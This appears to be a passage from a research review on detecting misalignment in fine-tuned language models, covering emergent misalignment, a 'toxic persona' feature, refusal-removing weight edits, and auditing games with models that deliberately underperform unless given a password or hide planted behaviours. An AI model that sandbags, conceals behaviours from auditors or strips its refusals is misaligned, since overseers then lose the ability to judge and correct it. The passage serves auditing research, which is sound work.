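The most powerful feature was one they call the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It was also active on role-play prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced such answers. The change in the feature's activation separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones.

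This supports the idea that emergent misalignment draws on something the model already had. The autoencoder learned its features before the fine-tuning, so the insecure code can't have created the toxic persona. The experiment shows that old features can control much of the behavior. Fine-tuning may also have created new concepts, which an autoencoder trained beforehand could not have found.

It also suggests that the choice between one representation and many habits was too simple. Several of the ten features concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while steering with a satire feature did increase falsehoods. Advice that was obviously bad tended to activate the sarcasm features, and subtly bad advice activated one for understatement. Insecure code had the most distinctive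 pattern of active features. Evans's malicious assistant therefore seems to be one of several characters that the fine-tuned model draws on.

An outsider could have found part of this variety from the models' answers alone. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open-weight models on eight kinds of misbehavior after training on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds of misbehavior they showed. But the answers alone could not give researchers a feature to turn up or down to see whether the behavior changed with it.

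Access to activations also gave OpenAI an earlier warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misaligned answers appeared only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%, when the models still scored zero for misalignment. It was also more active in a copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That copy scored zero on the main questions too, but it was more deceptive on other questions. A customer who relied on the main questions would have missed both changes.

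The researchers acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew what misbehavior to look for, a grading model could easily recognize it, and the fine-tuning was brief. They also ranked the features without the 44 questions, using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to pick them out from the rest.

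### The dispute over a common direction

Also in 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained copies of one open-weight model on different datasets. For each copy, they subtracted its average activation during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones. The resulting directions were nearly the same. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that their cosine similarities were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction from every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

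If this held generally, a developer could use one direction to detect or suppress emergent misalignment, whatever the training data. In August 2026, Li and colleagues tested this on datasets with different formats. They used datasets of bad advice, insecure code, and unpopular tastes in art and music. They also rewrote some of the advice and the tastes as code without changing the content. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the directions from each pair of models.

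| Model | Datasets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

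The high similarity figures all come from pairs in which both datasets were ordinary conversation. Changing only the format of the medical advice reduced the similarity considerably, so these directions reflect the data's format as well as malice.

Li and colleagues then tested the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Removal replaces an activation *h* with *h* − (*h*·*d*)*d*, where *d* is the direction scaled to length 1. One possible explanation for the increase is that the medical model's activations pointed partly away from the insecure-code direction. In that case *h*·*d* was negative, and setting it to zero would have moved the activations toward the misaligned end. General disruption may also have contributed,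 since Li and colleagues don't report removing a random direction for comparison.

High cosine similarities can also be misleading. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, so two differences between average activations may look alike only because both follow the directions of greatest variation. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) corrected for this by rescaling the activations to vary equally in all directions. In Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced the similarity between the directions for financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest similarity between any two of the paper's four datasets was 0.27, for insecure code and medical advice, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for repeated training on the same code.

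Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the directions share a component but are mostly distinct. Removing a medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from about 21% to 10%, while removing the insecure-code direction did not suppress it. Li and colleagues found that Drake and Eberstadt's closest pair was unrelated in Olmo, so the overlap may depend on the model and on how researchers measure it.

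Other results support a shared mechanism. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and ranked the attention heads by how far each moved the activations toward misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Restoring the original outputs of each copy's top five heads lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9%, from 50.7% to 12.5% and from 41.7% to 11.1%. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers had much less effect. These rates come from only nine questions. All three datasets were also advice, so the experiment can't show whether a model trained on code would rely on the same heads.

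Nadaf first looked for a common representation in the original Qwen2.5-14B, before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, so any differences in the activations had to come from the description. Nadaf summarized these differences with four directions for each of four subjects: code, medicine, finance and sports. On average, the sets of directions for two subjects had an overlap of 0.51, where identical sets score 1 and random sets score below 0.001.

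Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. So the original model could already represent a reckless speaker in a way common to code and advice, and this representation could cause broad misbehavior.

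But the removal also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in its training data, so it may have prevented misalignment only by preventing that learning. When Nadaf removed the directions from a model that was already misaligned, about a third of the misalignment disappeared. The rest may depend on something other than these directions, or removal may be less effective at that stage.

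These findings are compatible if the model has a general representation of a reckless speaker, which a prompt can bring out on any subject, but fine-tuning on insecure code draws on it less than fine-tuning on bad advice does. Drake and Eberstadt found that the training method matters too. LoRA training on insecure code moved Qwen2.5-32B toward the misaligned direction, and 3.4% of its answers were misaligned. Training all the weights on the same data moved it slightly away from that direction, and 0.3% were misaligned. A customer who saw only the full-weight result from a fine-tuning service might conclude that the model did not connect insecure code with malice, although LoRA training drew on that connection in the same model.

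*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, describes training in which neither the directions of the LoRA updates nor the sizes of the gradients consistently signaled when misalignment would begin. It also reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that this apparent effect was largely due to differences in answer length. OpenAI needed only 120 examples of secure code to realign GPT-4o, so it would be worth checking whether answer length played a part there.

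### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues predicted emergent misalignment without using a direction for malice. They averaged the original model's activations over the prompts in a harmful dataset, and measured a new question's distance from that average as 1 minus the cosine similarity. They fine-tuned the model on that dataset and gave it 822 prompts from real users that could plausibly get a harmful answer. A grading model scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, distance and harmfulness had an average rank correlation of −0.73, so questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. In the original models, the correlation was only −0.07.

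Outsiders had already noticed more misalignment on questions that resembled the training examples. Researchers can use the activations to measure this resemblance before any harmful training. The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well the measure works because Li and colleagues reported each correlation at the layer where it was strongest. The pattern did also appear in many other layers.

They also sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual answers, so distance can correlate strongly with the group averages even if it predicts individual scores poorly. For example, if distance explained only 10% of the variation in harmfulness between single prompts (a correlation of about −0.32), averaging 20 prompts at a time would divide the remaining 90% by 20, leaving 4.5%. Distance would then explain 10/14.5,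 or 69%, of the variation between groups (a correlation of about −0.83).

Another difficulty is that open-ended questions, which leave a model more room to say something harmful, tended to be closer to the three advice datasets. Insecure code did not have this problem, but the correlation for Gemma trained on it changed sign when Li and colleagues measured straight-line distance instead of cosine distance. Straight-line distance in that model mostly reflected the length of the activation vectors. Distance was also a poor predictor of the effect of small changes to one question, such as rewording it or adding a random token at the end. A direction fitted to the harmfulness scores did better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75.

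Distance between representations can explain why a behavior spreads, even when the training data contain nothing malicious. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on harmless examples, such as choosing farm animals for breeding by sex. On questions about people, the share of misaligned answers, such as ones that favored one sex at work, rose from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%. On the standard emergent misalignment questions, it stayed at or below 2%. Before training, the models already represented the questions about animals and people similarly, and training changed those representations in similar ways. This explanation doesn't require the models to have adopted an evil character, but the effect was much narrower than emergent misalignment.

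To support their argument that training on insecure code does not switch a model to an evil persona, Li and colleagues compared four models trained this way with the original models, which they either instructed to be evil or gave eight examples of evil answers. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 after fine-tuning, −0.08 with the instruction and 0.43 with the examples. But the correlations differed widely between models. With the instruction, the correlation was 0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as in the fine-tuned Olmo.

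The comparison shows that fine-tuning usually does something different from telling a model to be evil, but it doesn't rule out a persona that becomes more active as a question gets closer to the training data. In that case, a question's distance from the training data would predict where misalignment appears, and the persona features would explain what form it takes. Researchers could test this in an open-weight model by checking whether a feature like the toxic persona rises most on the questions closest to the training data, and whether distance still predicts harmful answers when they hold that feature constant.

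## When the same behavior comes from different mechanisms

Olmo gave misaligned answers after training on either bad medical advice or insecure code, but the internal directions associated with those answers were almost unrelated. Two models can evidently behave the same way through different mechanisms. How much this limits what someone with only fine-tuning access can learn depends on how often it happens and whether further fine-tuning can reveal the difference.

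A rough count shows why behavior alone can't single out a mechanism. Suppose a researcher gives a model with 7 billion weights 10,000 prompts and records the probability of each of 100,000 possible next tokens, which is far more than any fine-tuning service reports. She then has a billion numbers, and each one is an equation that the weights must satisfy:

*f_θ*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *xᵢ* for a prompt and *yᵢ* for the recorded output. A billion equations in 7 billion unknowns generally have a solution set of about 6 billion dimensions.

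More prompts would shrink this set but never reduce it to a single network, because some changes to the weights have no effect on any output. For example, a researcher can swap two neurons along with all their connections without creating a new mechanism. But the set can also contain networks with different mechanisms, such as one that multiplies and one that has memorized the products.

Cognitive scientists face the same problem when they compare models with people. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that similar outputs can come from different internal computations. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks, but this doesn't show that it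 makes choices by the same process as people.

The counting argument shows that matching behavior can't prove a shared mechanism, but only experiments can show how often the mechanisms differ. Training doesn't pick at random from all the weights that fit the data, and two similar training runs on one model may well produce similar mechanisms.

### What would count as the same mechanism

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two networks share a mechanism if their interpretations are equivalent. An interpretation is a description of how a network gets its answers, such as "sort the list, then check it". Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. This standard falls between requiring identical weights, which is too strict because swapping neurons would count as a difference, and requiring identical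 outputs, which is too loose.

The paper also offers a way to estimate this without writing the interpretations down. A researcher makes variants of each network by altering only components that play no part in the behavior, so each variant keeps its network's interpretation. She then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Closeness means how well a linear function of one set of activations predicts the other. If *q* is the share of comparisons in which the variant is closer, the score, called congruity, is

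*c* = 1 − |2*q* − 1|

If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer about half the time, which gives *c* = 1. If the variant is always closer, *c* = 0.

The researchers tested the score on networks whose algorithms they knew. Each network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were right at least 96% of the time, so accuracy could hardly distinguish them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

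They then applied it to the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits to complete these sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Some pairs from different families scored higher than the circuit studies would suggest, and the researchers could not explain why.

This method requires the weights and a circuit, which the researcher uses to determine which components she can safely alter. Several circuits can fit one network, so the choice of circuit may affect the result. The result also depends on how detailed the interpretation is. An interpretation as broad as "gives the right name" describes every network that does the task, so at that level they all share a mechanism. The paper proves that similar activations are weak evidence of equivalence when the interpretations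 are this broad. Large differences in activations are better evidence that interpretations differ, provided that small changes to a circuit cause only small changes in the activations.

Most comparisons of fine-tuned models use simpler measures than congruity, so each supports a narrower claim.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The best-known case concerns two ways of training the same model on the same task. It is possible to write any weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

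*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the component of the input along a direction *v*, multiplies it by a strength *σ* and outputs the result along a direction *u*. The parts with the largest *σ* have the most influence.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the strongest directions in models' weight matrices before and after training. They trained RoBERTa-base, an older language model, on six classification tasks and reached equivalent accuracy with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. They also studied versions of LLaMA2-7B trained on math or code. After full fine-tuning, nearly all of the strongest directions still closely resembled original ones. LoRA often added strong new directions with low cosine similarity to every original direction, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. These became rarer at very high ranks, and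 a LLaMA2-7B model trained on math at rank 2,048 had none.

The researchers then tested whether the intruder dimensions affected performance. In one LLaMA2-7B model trained on math, they shrank the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its size. Math accuracy fell by only 0.1%, but the model recovered a third of the general language ability it had lost in training. Shrinking original directions of similar strength made the loss worse. This is good causal evidence that intruder dimensions make a model forget what it learned before.

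The intruder dimensions are weaker evidence that LoRA and full fine-tuning solve the task differently. Accuracy barely depended on the size of these dimensions, so both models may have used much the same mechanism for the task. The models were also matched only on the task. LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, but more at high learning rates, and anyone could have found this without weight access by testing the models on unrelated text.

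Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, explain why only LoRA tends to produce intruders. From each layer's original weights, they calculate how strong an update must be in one direction to create an intruder. An update of total size 10, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared strengths, has a strength of 10 if it lies along one direction, but only 0.5 in each direction if it is spread evenly over 400. With a threshold of 3, only the concentrated update creates an intruder. LoRA concentrates its update in a few directions, while full fine-tuning spreads it out and stays below the threshold.

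The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of cases, but giving every layer the median measured threshold for its adapter did equally well. However, using the median requires measuring the thresholds first and can't identify which layers are at risk, whereas the prediction identified them with an AUC of 0.89. The share of layers with intruders also differed greatly between models. With adapters of rank 256, it was 0% in OLMo 2, 8% to 17% in Qwen and Llama models, and 91% in Mistral. Knowing that a model was trained with LoRA is therefore a poor guide to what its weights look like.

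Even equal scores for LoRA and full fine-tuning need checking. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews evidence that in earlier reports of equal performance, the best checkpoint was often chosen on the same data used for the reported scores, and differences were rarely tested for significance. With separate data for choosing checkpoints and 10 to 20 training runs, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on the larger tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that under reinforcement learning, LoRA moved the weights about seven times less than full fine-tuning and left the model's input and output layers untouched.

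A customer who fine-tunes two closed models to the same accuracy can't tell which of these changes either provider made. But she can test both models on unrelated tasks, where differences in forgetting would show up.

### Refusal that returns while the edit remains

A behavior can also disappear from a model and come back without the original mechanism coming back. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied this in five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They found a direction *d* associated with refusing harmful requests and edited the weights to suppress it. In its full form, the edit replaces each matrix *W* that writes to the model's main stream of activations with

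*W* − *ddᵀW*

so that the matrix can no longer write anything along *d*. On 100 harmful prompts, the average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6%.

They then fine-tuned all the weights on general questions and answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals. The average refusal rate rose to 61%. In models without the edit, the same training raised the rate only from 90% to 94%, so the training had specifically counteracted the edit.

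The obvious explanation is that training put the old weights back. To test this, let *E* be the change made by the edit and *U* the later change made by fine-tuning. The share of the edit that fine-tuning reversed is

*r* = −(*U*·*E*) / |*E*|²

where the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds them up. If training exactly undid the edit, *U* would equal −*E* and *r* would be 1. But *U* can be large while *r* stays small. With *E* = (−1, 0) and *U* = (0.005, 3), *r* is only 0.5%. Across 20 runs, which included a second edit that made answers shorter, *r* never exceeded 0.79%.

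So refusal came back by some other route, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. The model may have used existing circuits that don't involve *d*, or built new ones. It may even have gone back to using *d*. Training changed the weights along *d* 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but in a pattern almost unrelated to the original one, so a few new connections might write along *d* in response to different inputs. Applying the edit again and checking whether the model still refuses would help show whether it uses *d*, but the researchers did not try this.

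The averages also make the behavioral match look closer than it was. Only SOLAR-10.7B returned to its original refusal rate, with 60% before the edit and 62% after fine-tuning. The other four models originally refused at least 96% of the prompts and ended between 45% and 86%. Still, a researcher who saw only the answers might wrongly conclude that training had restored the original mechanism, and one who checked only whether the edit was still in the weights might wrongly conclude that the model still complied with harmful requests.

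### Equal averages and different questions

Sometimes a match disappears when a researcher looks at the individual answers. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured how readily models give in to a user who disagrees with them. They wrote a verdict on a moral question into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user state the opposite opinion. They measured how much more often the model switched sides after this disagreement than after a neutral remark. They did this for 240 moral accounts at 741 checkpoints from 30 open-weight models.

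Two models that gave in at similar average rates often gave in on different accounts, even when they shared a base model. Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant, for example, both come from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In one account, the narrator put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The user's disagreement raised the probability that the model would switch its answer from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant.

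Huang and Cai then tested how well a related model predicts where a released model gives in to pressure, beyond what the related model's answers without pressure already predict. For Tülu 3 8B, the model's own earlier checkpoint, from preference training, removed 85% of the prediction error those answers left. A sibling trained from the same base by another route removed 19%. For the 70B version, they used each related model to pick the fifth of the questions on which the released model gave in most. About 90% of the picks were correct using the model's own earlier checkpoint, compared with about 50% using a sibling and about 20% by chance.

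Outsiders can find this kind of difference without weight or fine-tuning access. If two fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 each praise 40% of bad poems, a researcher can check whether they praise the same ones. Overlap would not prove that the copies share a mechanism, but a clear lack of overlap would show that they have different habits despite flattering at the same rate.

The activations contained some information that the answers did not. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, a linear readout of a sibling's activations removed up to a further 26% of the prediction error. Some of this improvement may come from information about the questions, since readouts from unrelated models also helped, though usually less.

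### Activations that keep moving when the behavior returns

The training method can also affect a model's internals. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on math or programming problems, using either example solutions or reinforcement learning. For each of seven concepts, such as refusal and power-seeking, they measured the distance between a model's average activations on opposite examples after training, and divided it by the distance before training. Training on example solutions shrank several of these distances, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved them.

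On tests of safety, honesty and similar traits, scores moved by an average of 5.0 percentage points after training on examples and 1.5 points after reinforcement learning, so this is not a case of matched behavior. Behavior and activations tended to change together, with a correlation between 0.57 and 0.95 in absolute value for each of the seven concepts. This is some reassurance for people who can see only a model's answers, though part of the correlation may come from the contrast between the two training methods. If one method changes both behavior and activations a lot and the other changes neither, the two changes will correlate across all the models even if they are unrelated among models trained by the same method.

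Across the checkpoints from training on examples, some behaviors, including sycophancy, first moved away from the original model's level and then partly returned. The activations, however, were further from the original model's at each successive checkpoint. A model late in training could therefore behave more like the original than it had earlier, even though its activations resembled the original's less.

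Distances and similarity scores describe activations but don't show whether the mechanism had changed. Two sets of activations can differ mainly in ways that later layers ignore, as may have happened with the vectors for made-up names in Gemma. Nearly identical activations can also lead to different behavior. For example, (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but if the next layer triggers a refusal whenever the second number is positive, the model with the first activations refuses and the other complies.

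Elcock and colleagues measured distances but did not intervene on the model, for example by shrinking the intruder dimensions or exchanging activations between the two versions of Apertus. Their results therefore can't show that the smaller distances caused the changes in behavior.

### Equal refusal after different training

The closest match in behavior comes from an experiment that controlled the models' histories. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) made two versions of each of three sizes of Qwen1.5. They safety-trained one version on 1,000 prompts with safe answers. They trained the other on harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, then gave it the same safety training. They repeated this three times for each size. On 320 harmful requests, both versions complied less than 0.5% of the time on average.

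The researchers then looked for harmful concepts in the models' activations as they answered 800 other harmful prompts. They translated activations from the middle and later layers into the 20 most likely words, and had a language model judge which words named a harmful goal or a means to it. For a request for help with deception, for example, the list might include "phishing" even when the model refused.

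Versions with the harmful history had slightly more harmful words at all three sizes. The largest average difference, in the 4B model, was about 0.1 words per list of 20. But in the 7B model, the version with the harmful history had fewer harmful words on cybercrime and on abuse aimed at a group's identity.

The size of the difference also depended on the tool. For one run of the 4B model, the standard method gave a difference of 0.12, a simpler translation gave 0.05, and a translation fitted to the original model gave 0.30. In the 0.5B model, the simpler translation showed essentially no difference. The researchers read each version's activations while it wrote its own refusal, so some of the difference could come from the wording of the refusals. Giving both versions the same text would rule this out.

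The experiment is decent evidence that training history leaves traces that don't appear in refusal rates. It did not test whether the extra words affected the answers. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) reports the converse case, in which models differ internally even though they comply with harmful requests about equally often.

### Giving matched models the same further training

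Yang and colleagues also used a test that needs no access to activations. They trained both versions on the same harmful examples in the same order and measured how quickly each began to comply. The table gives the percentage of the 320 harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Harmful examples | 0.5B, safety training only | 0.5B, harmful training first | 4B, safety training only | 4B, harmful training first | 7B, safety training only | 7B, harmful training first |
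|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 32.9 | 44.8 | 43.3 | 47.3 |
| 400 | 27.0 | 31.6 | 36.1 | 45.9 | 43.6 | 47.2 |
| 800 | 22.9 | 30.1 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| 1,000 | 26.7 | 29.6 | 40.7 | 41.0 | 45.8 | 51.5 |

After 200 examples, the 4B model with the harmful history complied 12 percentage points more often than the other version, a gap about seven times its standard error. The 7B model's gap was 4 points, which was smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance. By 800 examples, the two 4B versions were equal again. A test at 800 examples alone would have missed the difference, so researchers need to test after several amounts of training, with several runs of each.

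Fine-tuning can therefore break a tie between models that ordinary tests can't separate. To see why, let *f*(*x*) be a model's tendency to comply with a request *x*. A small training step on another example, *x′*, changes it by about

*ηe* ∇*f*(*x*)·∇*f*(*x′*)

Here *η* is the learning rate, *e* depends on how badly the model predicted the training answer, and ∇*f*(*x*) lists how much *f*(*x*) changes with each weight. The dot product is large if the two requests depend on the same weights in the same way. Queries reveal *f* but not this dot product, which can differ between two models with the same *f*.

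The result is still a single number that adds up contributions from every weight in the network, so many internal arrangements can produce it. A different response doesn't guarantee a different mechanism either. The earlier toy network *f*(*x*) = *abx* doubles its input both when *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 and when *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 4, and any sensible description of the mechanism would be the same for both versions. But *a*² + *b*², which sets the speed of learning, is 5 in the first version and 16.25 in the second, so the second learns more than three times as fast, just because its weights are less evenly balanced.

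At least three explanations fit the results for the 4B model. The version with the harmful history may have kept some of its ability to write harmful answers, with safety training only suppressing it. It may instead have learned the later examples faster because it had already seen them, since both rounds of harmful training apparently drew on the same 1,000 prompts. Or the two versions may have refused in the same way but by different margins. For example, refusing might lead complying by 6 logits in one version and by 3 in the other. Both would always refuse if they gave their most likely answer, as they did in this test. Training that adds 4 logits to complying would change the second version's answer but not the first's.

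Sampling would help check the third explanation before any further training. If a model samples its answers according to their probabilities, it complies about 0.2% of the time when refusal leads by 6 logits, and about 5% of the time when refusal leads by 3. If sampling reveals such a gap, the two models already behaved differently, and the difference in how they respond to training needs no deeper explanation.

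A customer could run a similar experiment on flattery if the provider lets her keep training a model she has already fine-tuned. She would train one copy of GPT-4.1 to be blunt about poems, a second to flatter and then to be blunt, and a third on unrelated dialogues before the same training in bluntness. Once all three were equally blunt, even when she sampled their answers, she would fine-tune each on the same 50 flattering dialogues. If the second copy became flattering faster than the third, the cause would probably be its earlier training in flattery, not just the extra training.

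She still couldn't tell whether safety-style training in bluntness had left the old flattery circuit in place or had moved the weights to a point where flattery was easier to relearn. The result favors one mechanism only if the other predicts a different relapse. More training experiments would rule out more candidates, but each adds only a finite number of measurements, so the counting argument still applies. With access to the weights, she could look for the flattery circuit in the blunt model and disable it before the 50 dialogues. If the copy with the flattering history then relapsed no faster than the third copy, the leftover circuit would be the likely cause of the faster relapse.

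## Direct comparisons of auditing methods

Most of the experiments so far tested one method at a time, often on models that suited it. To compare methods fairly, researchers can plant a property in some models, give the models to auditors who don't know what the property is, and count how often each method leads the auditors to identify it. Several groups have done this since 2025, but few included fine-tuning among the methods.

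### A game about deliberate underperformance

The closest comparison of fine-tuning with methods that read activations is a game run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models (Taylor, Black et al., 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Cedar scored below its real ability on many kinds of task, and Oak did so only on a set of hacking puzzles. Both did better when the prompt contained a password, which showed that they had the ability. The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, performed as well as they could. A team of three or four auditors received the weights of all five models without knowing which ones were underperforming.

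The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and train probes, then another 80 in which they could also fine-tune the models. To win, they had to put the probability of underperformance at 90% or more for Cedar and Oak and at 50% or less for the other models.

| Model | What it was doing | Probability before fine-tuning | Probability after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforming on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
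| Oak | Underperforming on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Not underperforming | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Not underperforming | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Not underperforming | 95% | 95% |

By this standard, the auditors were right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Their first-phase success, on Oak, was shaky because they were more confident that it was holding back on a reasoning test (92%) than on the hacking puzzles (75%), when it was actually holding back on the puzzles and not the test. In the second phase, they gave Maple and Oak the same probability, which counted as right for one and wrong for the other.

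The auditors based most of their early guesses on transcripts and prompts. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's mistakes and called it the only model fit to deploy. They strongly suspected Yew, which was actually a copy of their trusted reference, a weak model, with extra layers that did nothing. Because they expected Yew to be more capable than the reference, its ordinary failures looked deliberate. They also searched for prompts that raised a model's score, expecting larger gains from a model that was deliberately underperforming. But unrelated prompts raised the scores of benign models too, and Cedar gained less than Yew.

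The probes did better, though the auditors hardly relied on them. To build one, the auditors told a model to play an honest or a dishonest character, gave it true and false statements, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two conditions. The probe's scores on the test tasks were clearly higher for Cedar than for the reference model. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's scores fell when they supplied the password, and that wrong answers alone did not explain the difference.

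But the probes also raised false alarms. Baobab and Oak overused double negatives, and the probes reacted to these whether or not the model was holding back. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small sample of ordinary conversations, but not compared with a larger one. Oak's probe failed completely, which the auditors noticed because its scores did not rise when they told Oak to answer badly. The researchers later tried a sparse autoencoder. Some of the most active features in Cedar and Oak related to errors and hedging, but the most active one in the unmodified Llama model related to refusing an unethical request, which would have looked just as suspicious.

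In the second phase, the auditors fine-tuned models on a single transcript in which a stronger model solved a problem from the test. They trained for many epochs and kept the model from the epoch with the highest test score. Cedar's gains on each task matched the amount it had been holding back fairly closely, and the auditors changed their minds about it. They ran out of time before training Oak on the hacking puzzles, or training Yew at all. The researchers found afterwards that training on one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on the puzzles by 35 percentage points. The password raised it by 13, so the gain from training was much larger than the amount Oak was hiding.

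Fine-tuning also improved benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it. The trusted reference gained 10 points on some reasoning problems. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so the models could repeat the moves in the demonstration. Choosing the best epoch by its test score probably inflated all of these gains.

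Taylor and colleagues conclude that training may be better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know whether the model was hiding an ability or just using it badly, but an auditor looking for deception does.

### Why the demonstration had to come from the same task

Training a model on correct solutions to hacking puzzles weakens a habit of failing those puzzles, because the model can't predict the solutions well while it keeps the habit. Training on solutions to other problems weakens the habit only if the model is also holding back on those problems, through the same mechanism.

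The model Cedar held back on many kinds of tasks, and training it on one worked science answer raised its score by 17 points on the hacking puzzles and 41 points on tic-tac-toe. The model Oak held back only on the hacking puzzles, so when it was trained on demonstrations of other tasks, there was no underperformance to correct. Training on one reasoning demonstration raised Oak's reasoning score by 7 points but did not raise its hacking score.

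Improvement across tasks was also an unreliable sign of underperformance. The trusted reference model gained 10 points on reasoning problems from a programming demonstration, as much as from a reasoning one. The auditors also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had restored hidden abilities in some earlier studies. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's test scores improved, and most fell.

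A customer with fine-tuning-only access could repeat much of this. She could submit ten solved problems to meet OpenAI's minimum, though she could choose only among the last three epochs. She would also need correct solutions, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. She couldn't estimate from the game how often to expect a false alarm, because it had one team of auditors and only two underperforming models, both built from the same Llama model.

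### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared more methods on many more models. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. For each behavior, they trained two versions on documents that describe it and two on conversations that demonstrate it. One version in each pair had stronger training against confessing the behavior.

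An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could always chat with the model, and all but one set included an additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior. This criterion is lenient, since a run could succeed with nine wrong guesses.

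In the announcement of March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues put the success rate at about 37% for chat alone and above 50% for the best query-based tools. The revised paper gives these figures:

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user messages | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

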